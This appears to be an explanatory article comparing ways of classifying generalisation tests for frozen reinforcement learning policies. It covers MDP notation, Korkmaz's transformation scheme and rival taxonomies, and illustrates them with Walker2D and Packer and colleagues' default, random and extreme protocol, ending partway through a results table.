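# Generalisation tests for reinforcement learning policies, classified by what is perturbed: transitions, policy or observations

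## Reinforcement learning policies and what a generalisation test measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts over many attempts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the program observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and the program that runs it is the *agent*.

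Policies often have to work under conditions that training did not include. The standard example in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a robot policy that developers train in simulation, for safety, and then run on a physical machine. A generalisation test is meant to predict how well a policy will perform after such a move. The tester changes the conditions in which the trained policy runs and measures how much reward it still collects. For example, the floor might become slippery, the motors might execute commands inaccurately, or the sensors might give wrong readings.

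### The loop and its symbols

One example of a reinforcement learning task is the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot with seven body parts that moves in a vertical plane. At each step the simulator holds a *state*, the positions and velocities of all the body parts. It passes the policy an *observation* of 17 numbers (eight positions and angles, and nine velocities). The policy returns an *action*, a torque between −1 and 1 for each of the six joints. The simulator applies the torques, advances the physics by 0.008 seconds, and produces the next state and a reward. The reward is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques.

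An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tips by more than one radian. A policy that walks at three metres per second for the full episode therefore collects about 4,000 points, and one that falls after one second at that speed collects about 500.

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In the notation of Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is a tuple

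$$M = (S, A, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward function. $\rho_0$ is the distribution of the first state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

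In many tasks the policy does not receive the whole state. A *partially observed* MDP adds a set of observations $O$ and an observation function $\phi$ that maps each state to what the policy receives, $o = \phi(s)$. The policy is then written $\pi(a \mid o)$, and full observation is the special case $o = s$. In Walker2D, for example, the observation omits the robot's horizontal position by default. This matters little, because walking well does not depend on how far the robot has gone. When the missing information matters more, a policy with memory can recover some of it from earlier observations.

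The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted. A policy's expected return in environment $M$ is

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

with $s_0$ drawn from $\rho_0$, each action from $\pi$, each next state from $P$, and $T$ the length of the episode. Discounting makes near rewards count for more than distant ones: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Published walker scores are normally plain totals, with $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a walker that earned four points a step could never pass 400.

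### Why a high training score is weak evidence

For years, researchers mostly tested a policy in the same environment they had trained it in. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) described this as common practice. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) still found it in much current work, and contrasted it with supervised learning, where the test data are routinely kept separate from the training data.

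The problem starts because training visits little of the state space. An agent tries many things early on, then settles into a routine and keeps meeting the same narrow range of states. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates the consequences in a small maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals carries the reward, and then disappears. An agent with memory could remember the colour. But once it has learned to take one path after green and another after purple, it can infer the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. Adding ice to the middle of the maze made the agents slip from one path to the other. Their returns dropped because they inferred the wrong colour from their location, even though every position they slid into was also reachable in the original maze.

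Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured the same weakness at a larger scale, with 160 agents in four simulated-robot environments. They let one trained agent control the robot for a while, then handed control to another that had trained separately on the same task. They took the handover states only from the first agent's high-return runs, so a competent controller could have carried on from them. Walkers trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) almost never fell when continuing from their own states, but fell in 70.1% of handovers from other PPO walkers. For a three-dimensional humanoid, the failure rate rose from 3.9% to 81.6%. For the four-legged Ant, PPO failures rose only from about 1% to 3.5%, probably because four legs are hard to topple. The size of the problem therefore depends on how easily the robot topples, and can't be judged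 from its training score.

The near-determinism of these simulated robots makes matters worse. According to Farama Foundation documentation, the randomness is in the initial state. Walker2D shifts each starting position and velocity by at most 0.005, after which the physics is deterministic. A policy can therefore score very well by learning something close to a single trajectory. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) criticised the standard set-ups for producing "trajectory-centric" policies, and found that more varied starting states gave policies that recovered from large pushes. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reported that policies trained from a narrow range of starting states often failed in states that training had probably never reached.

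*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) compared training return with performance under noise and altered physics, across five tasks and four kinds of change. Eighteen of the twenty correlations were negative, which suggests that variants with higher training returns tended to do worse under these changes. But each correlation rests on just seven variants of PPO, and only three of the twenty are statistically significant at the usual threshold. The safer reading is that training return was a poor guide to which variant would perform well under the changes. Training return has since lost much of its use for ranking raw skill too, because current algorithms can solve the hardest of these environments, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

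Newer robot policies show the same gap. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested a policy refined by reinforcement learning on two manipulation tasks with shifted positions. The policy succeeded in 51.0% of attempts at a shift of 5 cm and 18.3% at 10 cm. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations, without the reinforcement learning, succeeded in 89.3% of attempts at 5 cm and 72.3% at 10 cm.

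### A frozen policy under changed conditions

A generalisation test uses a *frozen policy* $\pi$, whose weights stay fixed, and an unperturbed *nominal environment* $M$. The tester runs $\pi$ in $M$ and again under changed conditions $M'$, then compares the average returns $J_M(\pi)$ and $J_{M'}(\pi)$. For instance, when Zhao and colleagues added Gaussian noise of scale 0.4 to the observations of PPO walkers, the average return fell from 3,724 to 938. Korkmaz gives a formal version of the test in which the tester applies a modification at every time step.

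The nominal run matters as much as the perturbed one. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) includes both in each 50-episode evaluation, with the first fourteen episodes as the baseline and the perturbation introduced at the fifteenth. The difference $J_M(\pi) - J_{M'}(\pi)$ is closely related to what Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation gap, the return on training conditions minus the return on test conditions. They warn against relying on the gap alone. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so a small loss is meaningful only if the nominal score is respectable.

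Running fresh episodes of the same environment is a weaker check. A new random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random draws, changes Walker2D's starting posture by thousandths. New seeds change more in environments with greater variety, such as Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels. Procgen policies train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range, which can expose memorised levels, though the new levels still come from the same generator. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes tests of this kind from "out-of-task" tests, which widen the range of starting states or add noise that training lacked. More recent advice favours the stricter kind. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends declaring the training and evaluation environments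 explicitly and ideally keeping them disjoint. For policies that manage communications networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole scenarios, such as link failures and high-load days, as well as seeds.

A test that changes the starting state may still fail to measure generalisation. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) calls a state reachable if some policy would have a non-zero chance of meeting it during training. A policy that has separately memorised the optimal action for every reachable state will score perfectly on any test that starts from reachable states, without having generalised at all. This is a limiting case for a large neural network in a continuous world, because no training run covers every reachable state. That gap in coverage is why the maze and relay experiments are informative, since they test reachable states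 that were not covered in training.

A score obtained after further training does not measure how well the original policy generalises. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that "testing" in this literature often just refers to the target environment, and that only the *zero-shot* setting forbids updates. In the robot study with shifted positions, extra training on a graded sequence of tasks raised success at 10 cm from 18.3% to 52.0%. This improvement is a result about the retraining method, and the frozen policy's score is still 18.3%.

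A frozen policy has fixed weights, but its memory can still change. Packer and colleagues distinguish *robust* policies, which perform acceptably across many environments without identifying the current one, from *adaptive* policies, which infer the current conditions from recent experience and adjust. A network with memory can adapt in this way with fixed weights. Kirk and colleagues allow such adaptation within a single episode but not across episodes. This limit affects some adaptive methods, including RL², which Packer and colleagues tested, because they train over several consecutive episodes in the same environment. Such a policy will score lower if the tester wipes its memory between episodes.

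### Generalisation and robustness

The two words overlap, and authors draw the line in different places. The clearest distinction concerns what the tester does with a collection of changed environments. Generalisation, as Xu and colleagues define it, is expected performance over a test distribution $q$. Robustness is performance in the worst case within an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M' \sim q}\left[J_{M'}(\pi)\right] \qquad \text{as against} \qquad \min_{M' \in \mathcal{U}} J_{M'}(\pi).$$

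Average and minimum scores can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, one walking policy might score 4,000 on nine floor surfaces and 200 on a tenth, while another scores 3,000 on all ten. The first has the higher average (3,620 against 3,000) but the lower minimum (200 against 3,000).

Other papers treat generalisation as a form of robustness, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues describe generalisation as robustness, meaning insensitivity to noise and to altered physical parameters, and score it with averages. Kirk and colleagues treat worst-case methods as a sub-problem of generalisation. In an older usage, generalising means acting well in states of a single MDP that training did not visit. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses that sense and argues that performance across different MDPs is a separate and much harder problem. Korkmaz's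 "base generalisation" also concerns one MDP, but it compares two policies after equal amounts of training, so it measures the algorithms that produced them.

Xu and colleagues argue that robustness and generalisation overlap, because a policy that tolerates noisy observations has in effect generalised to states close to its training data. This argument depends heavily on the states being close. Lan and colleagues tested walkers trained to withstand adversarially perturbed observations. When these took over from ordinary PPO walkers, they fell 75.1% of the time, slightly more often than ordinary PPO agents did. On the one-legged Hopper, the same training cut failures from 56.5% to 36.8%. Robustness near familiar states can therefore carry over to distant ones, but this should be tested rather than assumed.

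Success under a mild change does not guarantee success under a severe one. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested twelve humanoid-robot policies at three levels of change to scenery, lighting and camera conditions, and the policy that led at the lowest level did not lead at either of the other two.

### Where a tester can intervene

In each step of the loop, the state produces an observation, the policy maps the observation to an action, and the action leads to the next state. A tester can change any of these three links.

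| Link | What the tester alters | What stays as it was | Example with the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| State to observation | The observation $o$ that the policy receives | The true state and the physics | A joint-angle reading is off by two degrees |
| Observation to action | The policy's action distribution, or the chosen action before execution | The observation and the physics | The knee torque is weaker than the policy commanded |
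| Action to next state | The transition probabilities $P$ | The policy and the observation function | The floor has less friction |

The effects of perturbing the transitions, the policy or the observations can be separated only within a single step. A false sensor reading produces a wrong torque, which changes the posture, so the next observation differs even if the sensor has recovered. A fall at step 300 is therefore not enough to identify which of the three the tester perturbed.

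The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. Zhao and colleagues split the loop into sensor, actuation and dynamics modules, and count all three as part of the environment. *The Informational Cost of Agency* counts noise on observations and actions as a change to the agent, and extra gravity or a push to the torso as a change to the environment. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano-playing hands, groups observations, actions and rewards as "signals", separate from gravity, friction and the hands' initial pose.

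That last scheme also includes the reward and the starting state. Changing the starting state, as in the relay experiments, puts the policy somewhere new but does not change the loop itself. Changing the reward for a frozen policy changes only the robot's score, and its movements stay exactly the same, unless the policy takes past rewards as an input, as RL² does.

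## Classifying tests by the component that is changed

Developers often alter a task during training so that the policy will cope with more conditions. For example, they might crop or rotate the camera images, or train a robot against an adversary that pushes it. Korkmaz classifies these alterations by the part of the Markov decision process that they change, then turns each one into a generalisation test by applying it to a trained policy.

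### Four transformations

The scheme starts from a generic learning algorithm and its history $H_t$, which records the policy $\pi_t$, state $s_t$, action $a_t$, next state $s'_t$ and reward $r_t$ for every step so far.

A transforming method is a sequence of functions $F_t$. At each step, $F_t$ takes the history up to the previous step and one current quantity, and returns a replacement for that quantity. Definitions 3.4 to 3.7 in the survey cover four such quantities. In the table, $H$ is the history up to the previous step, and every other symbol refers to the current step.

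| Definition | Quantity replaced | Rule | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Reward | $\hat r = F(H, r)$ | Randomised rewards that encourage exploration |
| 3.5 | State | $\hat s = F(H, s)$ | Cropped, rotated or shifted images |
| 3.6 | Transition probability | $\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = F(H, s, a, s')$ | An adversary that disturbs a simulated robot's movements |
| 3.7 | Action distribution | $\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s) = F(H, s, \pi(\cdot \mid s))$ | Occasional random actions |

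The random actions in the last row come from ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random action with probability $\epsilon$. With four available actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the function $F$ turns a policy that always takes the highest-valued action into one that takes it 92.5% of the time.

Because these functions have access to the history, they can do more than make a fixed change to the environment, such as lowering the friction by the same amount at every step. They can start at step 300, stop after ten interventions, or output the state from three steps earlier. The history also contains the policy, so $F$ can use the network's weights to find the change that reduces the return most. Definition 3.6 only requires $F$ to output a real number, so in practice the tester must also check that the new probabilities sum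 to one over the possible next states.

Definition 3.8 turns a transformation into a test. The tester runs the trained policy in the original environment and applies $F_t$ at each step. The history now consists of the transitions this policy has produced. Random actions test how well the policy recovers from mistakes, and shifted images test how well it copes with a misaligned camera.

Korkmaz also has a category called algorithmic generalisation, for changes to the training algorithm such as dropout or penalties on large weights. This category has no matching test, because a frozen policy is no longer being trained. Korkmaz counts a random layer at the front of the network as a state transformation, since it amounts to noise on the input, but counts the same layer deeper in the network as algorithmic. In a test with frozen weights, noise in a deeper layer would change the action distribution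 but not the observation, so it would fit best under Definition 3.7.

### The grid of training methods and tests

Korkmaz writes the training method as a subscript and the test as a superscript. For example, $\mathcal{G}_S^{\pi}$ means training with transformed states and testing with a transformed policy. A superscript alone, as in $\mathcal{G}^S$, denotes a test without specifying a training method. Pairing each training method with each test gives a grid.

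| Training | Test: states | Test: transitions | Test: policy | Test: rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | $\mathcal{G}^S$ | $\mathcal{G}^{\mathcal{P}}$ | $\mathcal{G}^{\pi}$ | $\mathcal{G}^R$ |
| Changed algorithm | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathbb{A}}^S$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathbb{A}}^{\mathcal{P}}$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathbb{A}}^{\pi}$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathbb{A}}^R$ |
| Transformed states | $\mathcal{G}_S^S$ | $\mathcal{G}_S^{\mathcal{P}}$ | $\mathcal{G}_S^{\pi}$ | $\mathcal{G}_S^R$ |
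| Transformed transitions | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{P}}^S$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{P}}^{\mathcal{P}}$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{P}}^{\pi}$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{P}}^R$ |
| Transformed policy | $\mathcal{G}_{\pi}^S$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\pi}^{\mathcal{P}}$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\pi}^{\pi}$ | $\mathcal{G}_{\pi}^R$ |
| Transformed rewards | $\mathcal{G}_R^S$ | $\mathcal{G}_R^{\mathcal{P}}$ | $\mathcal{G}_R^{\pi}$ | $\mathcal{G}_R^R$ |

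Few robustness papers report results for much of this grid. Korkmaz notes that work on robust training rarely uses the tests that other researchers have proposed, and warns that improving one aspect of generalisation can worsen another.

The notation records which component changed, but not how or by how much, so two policies in the same cell may have faced quite different conditions. Korkmaz's example of $\mathcal{G}_S^S$ is an experiment on Atari games with policies trained to withstand small worst-case changes to their input. The test instead used changes such as blurring, shifted images and altered brightness, and these policies generalised worse than ones with ordinary training. Training and testing both transformed the states, so both are marked $S$.

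The "no transformation" row also excludes some training that most researchers would call standard. For example, ε-greedy exploration counts as a policy transformation, so a game-playing policy trained with it and then tested on noisy images belongs under $\mathcal{G}_{\pi}^S$.

### Why the reward drops out when the policy is frozen

An ordinary frozen policy selects actions from observations alone. The probability of an episode $\tau$ is

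$$p(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid \phi(s_t))\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and the reward function does not appear in it. If a tester replaces the rewards $r_t$ with $\hat r_t$, every episode remains exactly as likely as before. The return falls by

$$J_M(\pi) - J_{M'}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (r_t - \hat r_t)\right],$$

which the tester can calculate from recordings of the nominal episodes without running the policy again.

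Suppose a tester makes Walker2D's torque penalty 100 times larger. The penalty for using all six joints at full torque would rise from 0.006 to 0.6 points a step. A walker that used to score 4,000 might drop to about 3,400 at worst, but its gait would be exactly the same. The new score would give some indication of how much torque the gait uses, but not of whether the policy generalises. During training the same change could matter a great deal, because the agent could learn a gentler gait. The grid therefore has a row for rewards, but its rewards column contains no information about how a frozen policy's behaviour changes.

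*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) also leaves reward changes out of its scheme because the reward function is only used during training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that can falsify the rewards an agent receives. The agent uses those rewards to update its policy, so the false values affect a policy that is still learning but not an ordinary frozen one.

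There are two kinds of exception. The first is policies such as RL², which take past rewards as an input, so a false reward works like a false sensor reading. The second is policies that receive a description of their goal, such as the coordinates of a robot's target. Kirk and colleagues point out that where the reward varies, a policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy could solve every version of the task. If a tester moves the target and updates the coordinates, the robot may well behave differently, but this is because its input has changed. If the coordinates stay as they were, the robot heads for the old location, and its low score reflects missing information and is poor evidence about generalisation.

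Benchmark designers seem to have had the same problem. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 20 vary the reward, but none varies only the reward.

### What "modifying the state" means

Definition 3.5 is ambiguous. Its heading refers to observations, but its text describes modifying the "state chosen" at time $t$. This could mean moving the robot to a different posture, or leaving it where it is and giving the policy a false observation. Korkmaz's MDP has no separate observation function, so $s_t$ stands for both what the policy receives and the state from which the environment moves on. The generic algorithm also allows the first interpretation, because it need not continue from the state that its last action produced, much as a programmer can reset a simulator to any posture.

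A small example shows how much the choice of component matters. A marker sits at position $x$ on a line, and the policy tries to return it to zero by choosing the action $a = -x$. The next position is $x + a$. The marker starts at zero, and the tester introduces a change of +1.

| What the tester changes by +1 | Position the policy receives | Action | True position when the action takes effect | Next position |
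|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading only | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The true position, before the policy acts | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The true position, after the policy has chosen its action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the marker has moved before the policy acts, the action corrects the error, but if only the reading is wrong, the same action creates one. If the marker moves after the policy has chosen its action, the policy can't correct the error until the next step.

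Schott and colleagues separate all three cases, calling the false reading an observation perturbation, a move before the next decision a "next state" perturbation, and a move after the decision a "current state" perturbation. Their example of a current state perturbation is an autonomous car that decides to change lanes just before the surrounding cars move.

Korkmaz's examples mostly support the interpretation in which the policy receives a false reading of the true state. They include image augmentation and adversarial changes to the input, neither of which changes the state of the game or robot. Definition 3.5 is therefore best read as covering observation perturbations. Changing the true state during an episode affects where the episode goes next, so it is a transition perturbation.

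Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, provide a clear case of moving the true state. They used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which one policy controls two cooks who make and deliver soup. Before an episode begins, an attacker may put extra onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot. The attacker searches for the starting arrangement $\hat s^e_0$ of the kitchen that minimises the expected reward:

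$$\min_{\hat s^e_0}\ \rho(\pi, \hat s^e_0, s^a_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(s^e_0, \hat s^e_0) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\rho$ is the expected reward, $s^a_0$ is the starting state of the cooks, and $D$ counts the items added. Every arrangement must also be reachable in ordinary play. Simulating every arrangement would take too long, so Wang and Liu use the network's gradients to estimate which additions would do most to make the policy abandon its usual actions.

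The policies received an accurate description of the altered kitchen. Rewards still fell significantly, even though the additions rarely interfered with the cooks' original routes. The most likely explanation is that the policies responded badly to accurate but unfamiliar inputs, in which case better sensors would not have helped. If the extra onion had existed only in the policy's input, a cook might have tried to pick up something that was not there. If a tester reports only that they "perturbed the state", readers cannot tell which of these two situations was tested.

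### How other schemes divide the loop

Other researchers have divided the same loop differently, partly because they were classifying different things. Schott and colleagues classify adversarial attacks, while Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, classify methods for training robust policies. Kirk and colleagues classify benchmark environments, and Gu and colleagues define the settings of a benchmark.

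The largest disagreement is over altered actions. Schott and colleagues describe attacks at two levels. At the lower level, an attack perturbs one of five elements: the observation, the action, the current state, the transition function or the next state. At the upper level, it alters either the observation function or the dynamics. They place action perturbations under dynamics because a changed action leads to a different next state. The policy cannot directly tell whether that difference came from a changed action, such as when a motor is weak, or a changed transition function, such as when a leg is heavier.

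The difference does matter in practice to someone running tests. Schott and colleagues point out that observation and action perturbations only require changing a list of numbers, which is easy in any environment, while perturbing the state or the transition function requires access to the simulator. They also note that action perturbations produce a narrower range of changes to the dynamics. Korkmaz's scheme classes altered actions as changes to the policy, which reflects where the tester intervenes and how much work the test takes to set up.

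The upper level also separates perturbations by how their effects spread. A false reading at one step changes the rest of the episode only if it changes the action, whereas a change to the dynamics acts directly on the next state, whatever the policy does. If a policy's return stays high despite a few false readings, the policy may have handled them well or ignored the affected sensor.

Moos and colleagues sort methods into four classes: transition, disturbance, action and observation. A *transition* method trains against a set of possible transition functions and handles uncertain rewards similarly. A *disturbance* method trains against external forces, such as an adversary pushing on the robot's body. Korkmaz puts that kind of adversary under transitions. Moos and colleagues point out that a drop in friction works like a push and a rise like an opposing force, so these two classes reflect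 how a researcher models a change more than what physically happens. They also argue that methods in all four classes work by changing the transitions the agent experiences. This is a good reason to study the four classes together, but a tester cannot use it to decide which part of the system to modify.

Kirk and colleagues list variation in the state (meaning the distribution of starting states), dynamics, observation and reward. They assume a fixed set of actions and have no class for altered actions, so a weak motor has to count as a change in dynamics. Their scheme also holds each variation constant within an episode, so it covers a floor that is slippery throughout. It covers a push at step 300 only if the whole schedule of pushes counts as part of the environment's settings.

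Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' catalogue, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the observations and 19 the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to the fact that rearranging objects or changing how a scene looks is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Newer tools have made physics easier to vary. Gu and colleagues' benchmark covers more than 60 tasks and includes settings for gravity, wind and the shape of the robot, although not every task supports every type of change.

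Gu and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to the division into transitions, policy and observations. It has three "disruptors", modules that alter the observation, the action or the environment. The observation disruptor can falsify rewards as well as states. The environment disruptor can change both the transition probabilities and the true reward function, so readers cannot tell from its name whether a test changed the physics or only the scoring.

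*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest scheme. It starts from the joint probability $p(s, o, a, s', r)$ of everything that happens in one step and identifies five sources of change: the initial-state distribution, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. "Policy implementation" means the mechanism that produces actions during a run. Separating this from the policy being learned avoids the common mistake of treating changes from ordinary training as perturbations.

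Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of published studies and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The gap probably comes from their choice of studies, because Schott and colleagues review many attacks on observations, and Gu and colleagues tested policies with noise on both observations and actions.

### Nine tests under five schemes

The table below sorts nine tests under five of these schemes. Some entries are the researchers' own examples, and others follow from their definitions.

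| Test | Korkmaz | Schott and colleagues | Moos and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy joint-angle reading | State | Observation | Observation | Observation | Observation |
| Slippery floor | Transition | Dynamics | Transition | Dynamics | Environment |
| Push to the torso | Transition | Dynamics | Disturbance | Dynamics | Environment |
| Weakened knee torque | Policy | Dynamics | Action | Dynamics | Action |
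| Different starting posture | No clear class | No class | No class | State | Environment |
| Sensor delay | State | Observation | Observation | Observation | Observation |
| Moved goal | Reward | Set aside | Transition and reward | Reward | Environment |
| New set of actions | Policy | Set aside | No class | Set aside | No class |
| Second robot that interferes | Transition | Dynamics | Disturbance | Dynamics, but not covered | Environment |

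The schemes differ most in how they classify changes to **start states**. Korkmaz's MDP includes a starting distribution $\rho_0$, but none of the four definitions describes a change to it. A changed starting posture fits Definition 3.5 only if "modifying the state" means moving the robot. Schott and colleagues' model has no starting distribution. Gu and colleagues count the initial distance between a robot and a door as part of the environment, although moving the door doesn't change the laws of motion. Wibowo and colleagues put start states in a separate class, which is the better choice because a new start doesn't change the loop.

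The same behaviour can be classified in two ways when a test introduces a delay. If a sensor delivers each state three steps late, so that $\hat s_t = s_{t-3}$, a policy without memory draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t-3})$. If instead the sensor has no delay but the motor executes each command three steps late, the action executed at step $t$ again comes from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t-3})$. After the first few steps the robot behaves the same way in both cases, yet Gu and colleagues' scheme would put the sensor delay under observations and the motor delay under actions. A scheme in which the observation depends only on the current state also cannot directly represent a delayed sensor. The usual remedy is to store the last few readings as part of the state. Korkmaz's functions do not need this because they already have access to the history.

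**Moved goals** fall into different classes depending on how the designer has represented the goal. If the goal is only a term in the reward function, moving it changes only the score of a frozen policy. If it is a visible object, moving it before the episode changes the starting state, and the policy observes the new position correctly. The table's "reward" entries are therefore incomplete for a policy that can detect its goal.

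**New action sets** do not fit well into any of the classes. Korkmaz places work on new actions under policy transformations, but Definition 3.7 covers only changes from one distribution over the action set $A$ to another over the same set. Removing an action fits this definition, because the tester can set its probability to zero and rescale the others. Adding one does not. A frozen network with six outputs also has no output for a seventh action, unless its designers built it to take a description of the available actions as input. Schott and colleagues set such changes aside as a separate kind of problem.

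**Other agents** look like part of the environment to the policy. Schott and colleagues use surrounding cars that change speed as an example of altered dynamics, and one of Gu and colleagues' tasks adds a second robot arm that obstructs the first. If the second arm reacts only to the current state, its behaviour amounts to a new transition function. An opponent that remembers earlier moves or continues to learn is harder to classify, because the next state depends on more than the current state and action. Korkmaz's history-dependent functions can represent such an opponent directly. Kirk and colleagues accept that other agents could in principle count as dynamics, but leave them out because research on them tends to use quite different methods.

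## Changing how the environment responds: transition perturbations

A transition perturbation changes which state follows an action, without altering the policy's observations or its choice of action. Testers use such changes to predict how well a policy will work on a real machine, whose weight, joints and surroundings never exactly match those in the simulator.

### How testers change the dynamics

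In a simplified form of the model that Zhao and colleagues use, one step of a simulated robot's physics is

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(h(s_t, u_t; \theta),\, \sigma\big).$$

Here $u_t$ is the force the motors produce, $h$ is the physics engine, $\theta$ holds physical parameters such as gravity, mass and friction, and $\sigma$ is the size of a random disturbance. In the simplest tests, the tester changes $\theta$ before an episode and keeps it fixed throughout.

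Raising $\sigma$ instead adds random process noise, such as gusts of wind, drawn afresh at every step. Noise tests a policy differently from a changed parameter because independent draws partly cancel out. Without corrections from the policy, 100 random pushes of typical size 1 would add up to about 10, while 100 pushes of size 1 in the same direction would add up to 100. A policy can therefore tolerate strong noise but fail under a much smaller constant force.

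An external push is a force that the tester applies to the robot's body at a chosen moment, usually to find out whether the policy can recover. The tester can also overwrite the simulator's state, for example by moving an object or bending a leg. Such an edit can create a posture that no physical event would produce. If the tester repeats the edit at every step by a fixed rule, the environment has a new transition function.

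### Contextual MDPs

A *contextual MDP* describes a whole family of environments. In the version that matters here, the members share their states, actions and rewards, and a parameter $c$, the context, selects the transition probabilities:

$$M_c = (S, A, P_c, r, \rho_0, \gamma), \qquad c \sim q.$$

For a walking robot, $c$ might be the torso's mass and the floor's friction, which the simulator draws from $q$ at the start of each episode and then holds constant. The context is visible if the policy's observation includes $c$, and hidden otherwise.

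A low score can mean different things depending on whether the policy observes the parameter that changes. Suppose short steps work best on ice and long steps on carpet. A policy that receives the friction value can learn both gaits. A policy with neither the value nor memory must use one gait everywhere, so it will lose return on some floors however long it trains. A policy with memory can do better because it can detect ice from its first slip.

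*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of producing contexts. In procedural generation, a seed determines the level, and in controllable environments, the tester sets individual components. Seeds have no useful order, so level 201 may be nothing like level 200, but a physical parameter lets the tester measure how far a test environment is from the training environments.

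### Default, random and extreme ranges

Packer and colleagues built their protocol on such distances. They prepared three versions of each of six simulated tasks. The default version keeps every parameter at its usual value. The random version draws each parameter from a range around that value at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws from the two ranges on either side. They used these values for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot:

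| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Power multiplies the motor forces, so changing it is an action perturbation, and the protocol mixes two kinds of change. In the extreme version, all three parameters are always unusual, so a robot with very high joint friction but an ordinary torso appears in neither the random nor the extreme version.

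Packer and colleagues counted successes instead of measuring reward. In HalfCheetah, the robot succeeds if it walks 20 metres. A heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, so it changes the reward even if the robot walks just as far.

They trained a separate policy on each version and tested it on all three, which gives nine success rates per task and algorithm. Writing the training version first and the test version second, with D, R and E for default, random and extreme, they summarised these rates in three scores:

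$$\text{Default} = DD, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = RR, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{DR \times DE \times RE}.$$

Interpolation measures success in environments like those in training, and extrapolation measures success outside them. The cube root of the product of the three success rates is their geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Success rates of 80%, 40% and 10% give a score of 32%, and a single zero makes the score zero.

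The main comparison included two standard algorithms, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C). It also included EPOpt, which trains on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns, and RL², the adaptive method with memory. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes, and the scores below are percentages averaged over the six tasks and five runs.

| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
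|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
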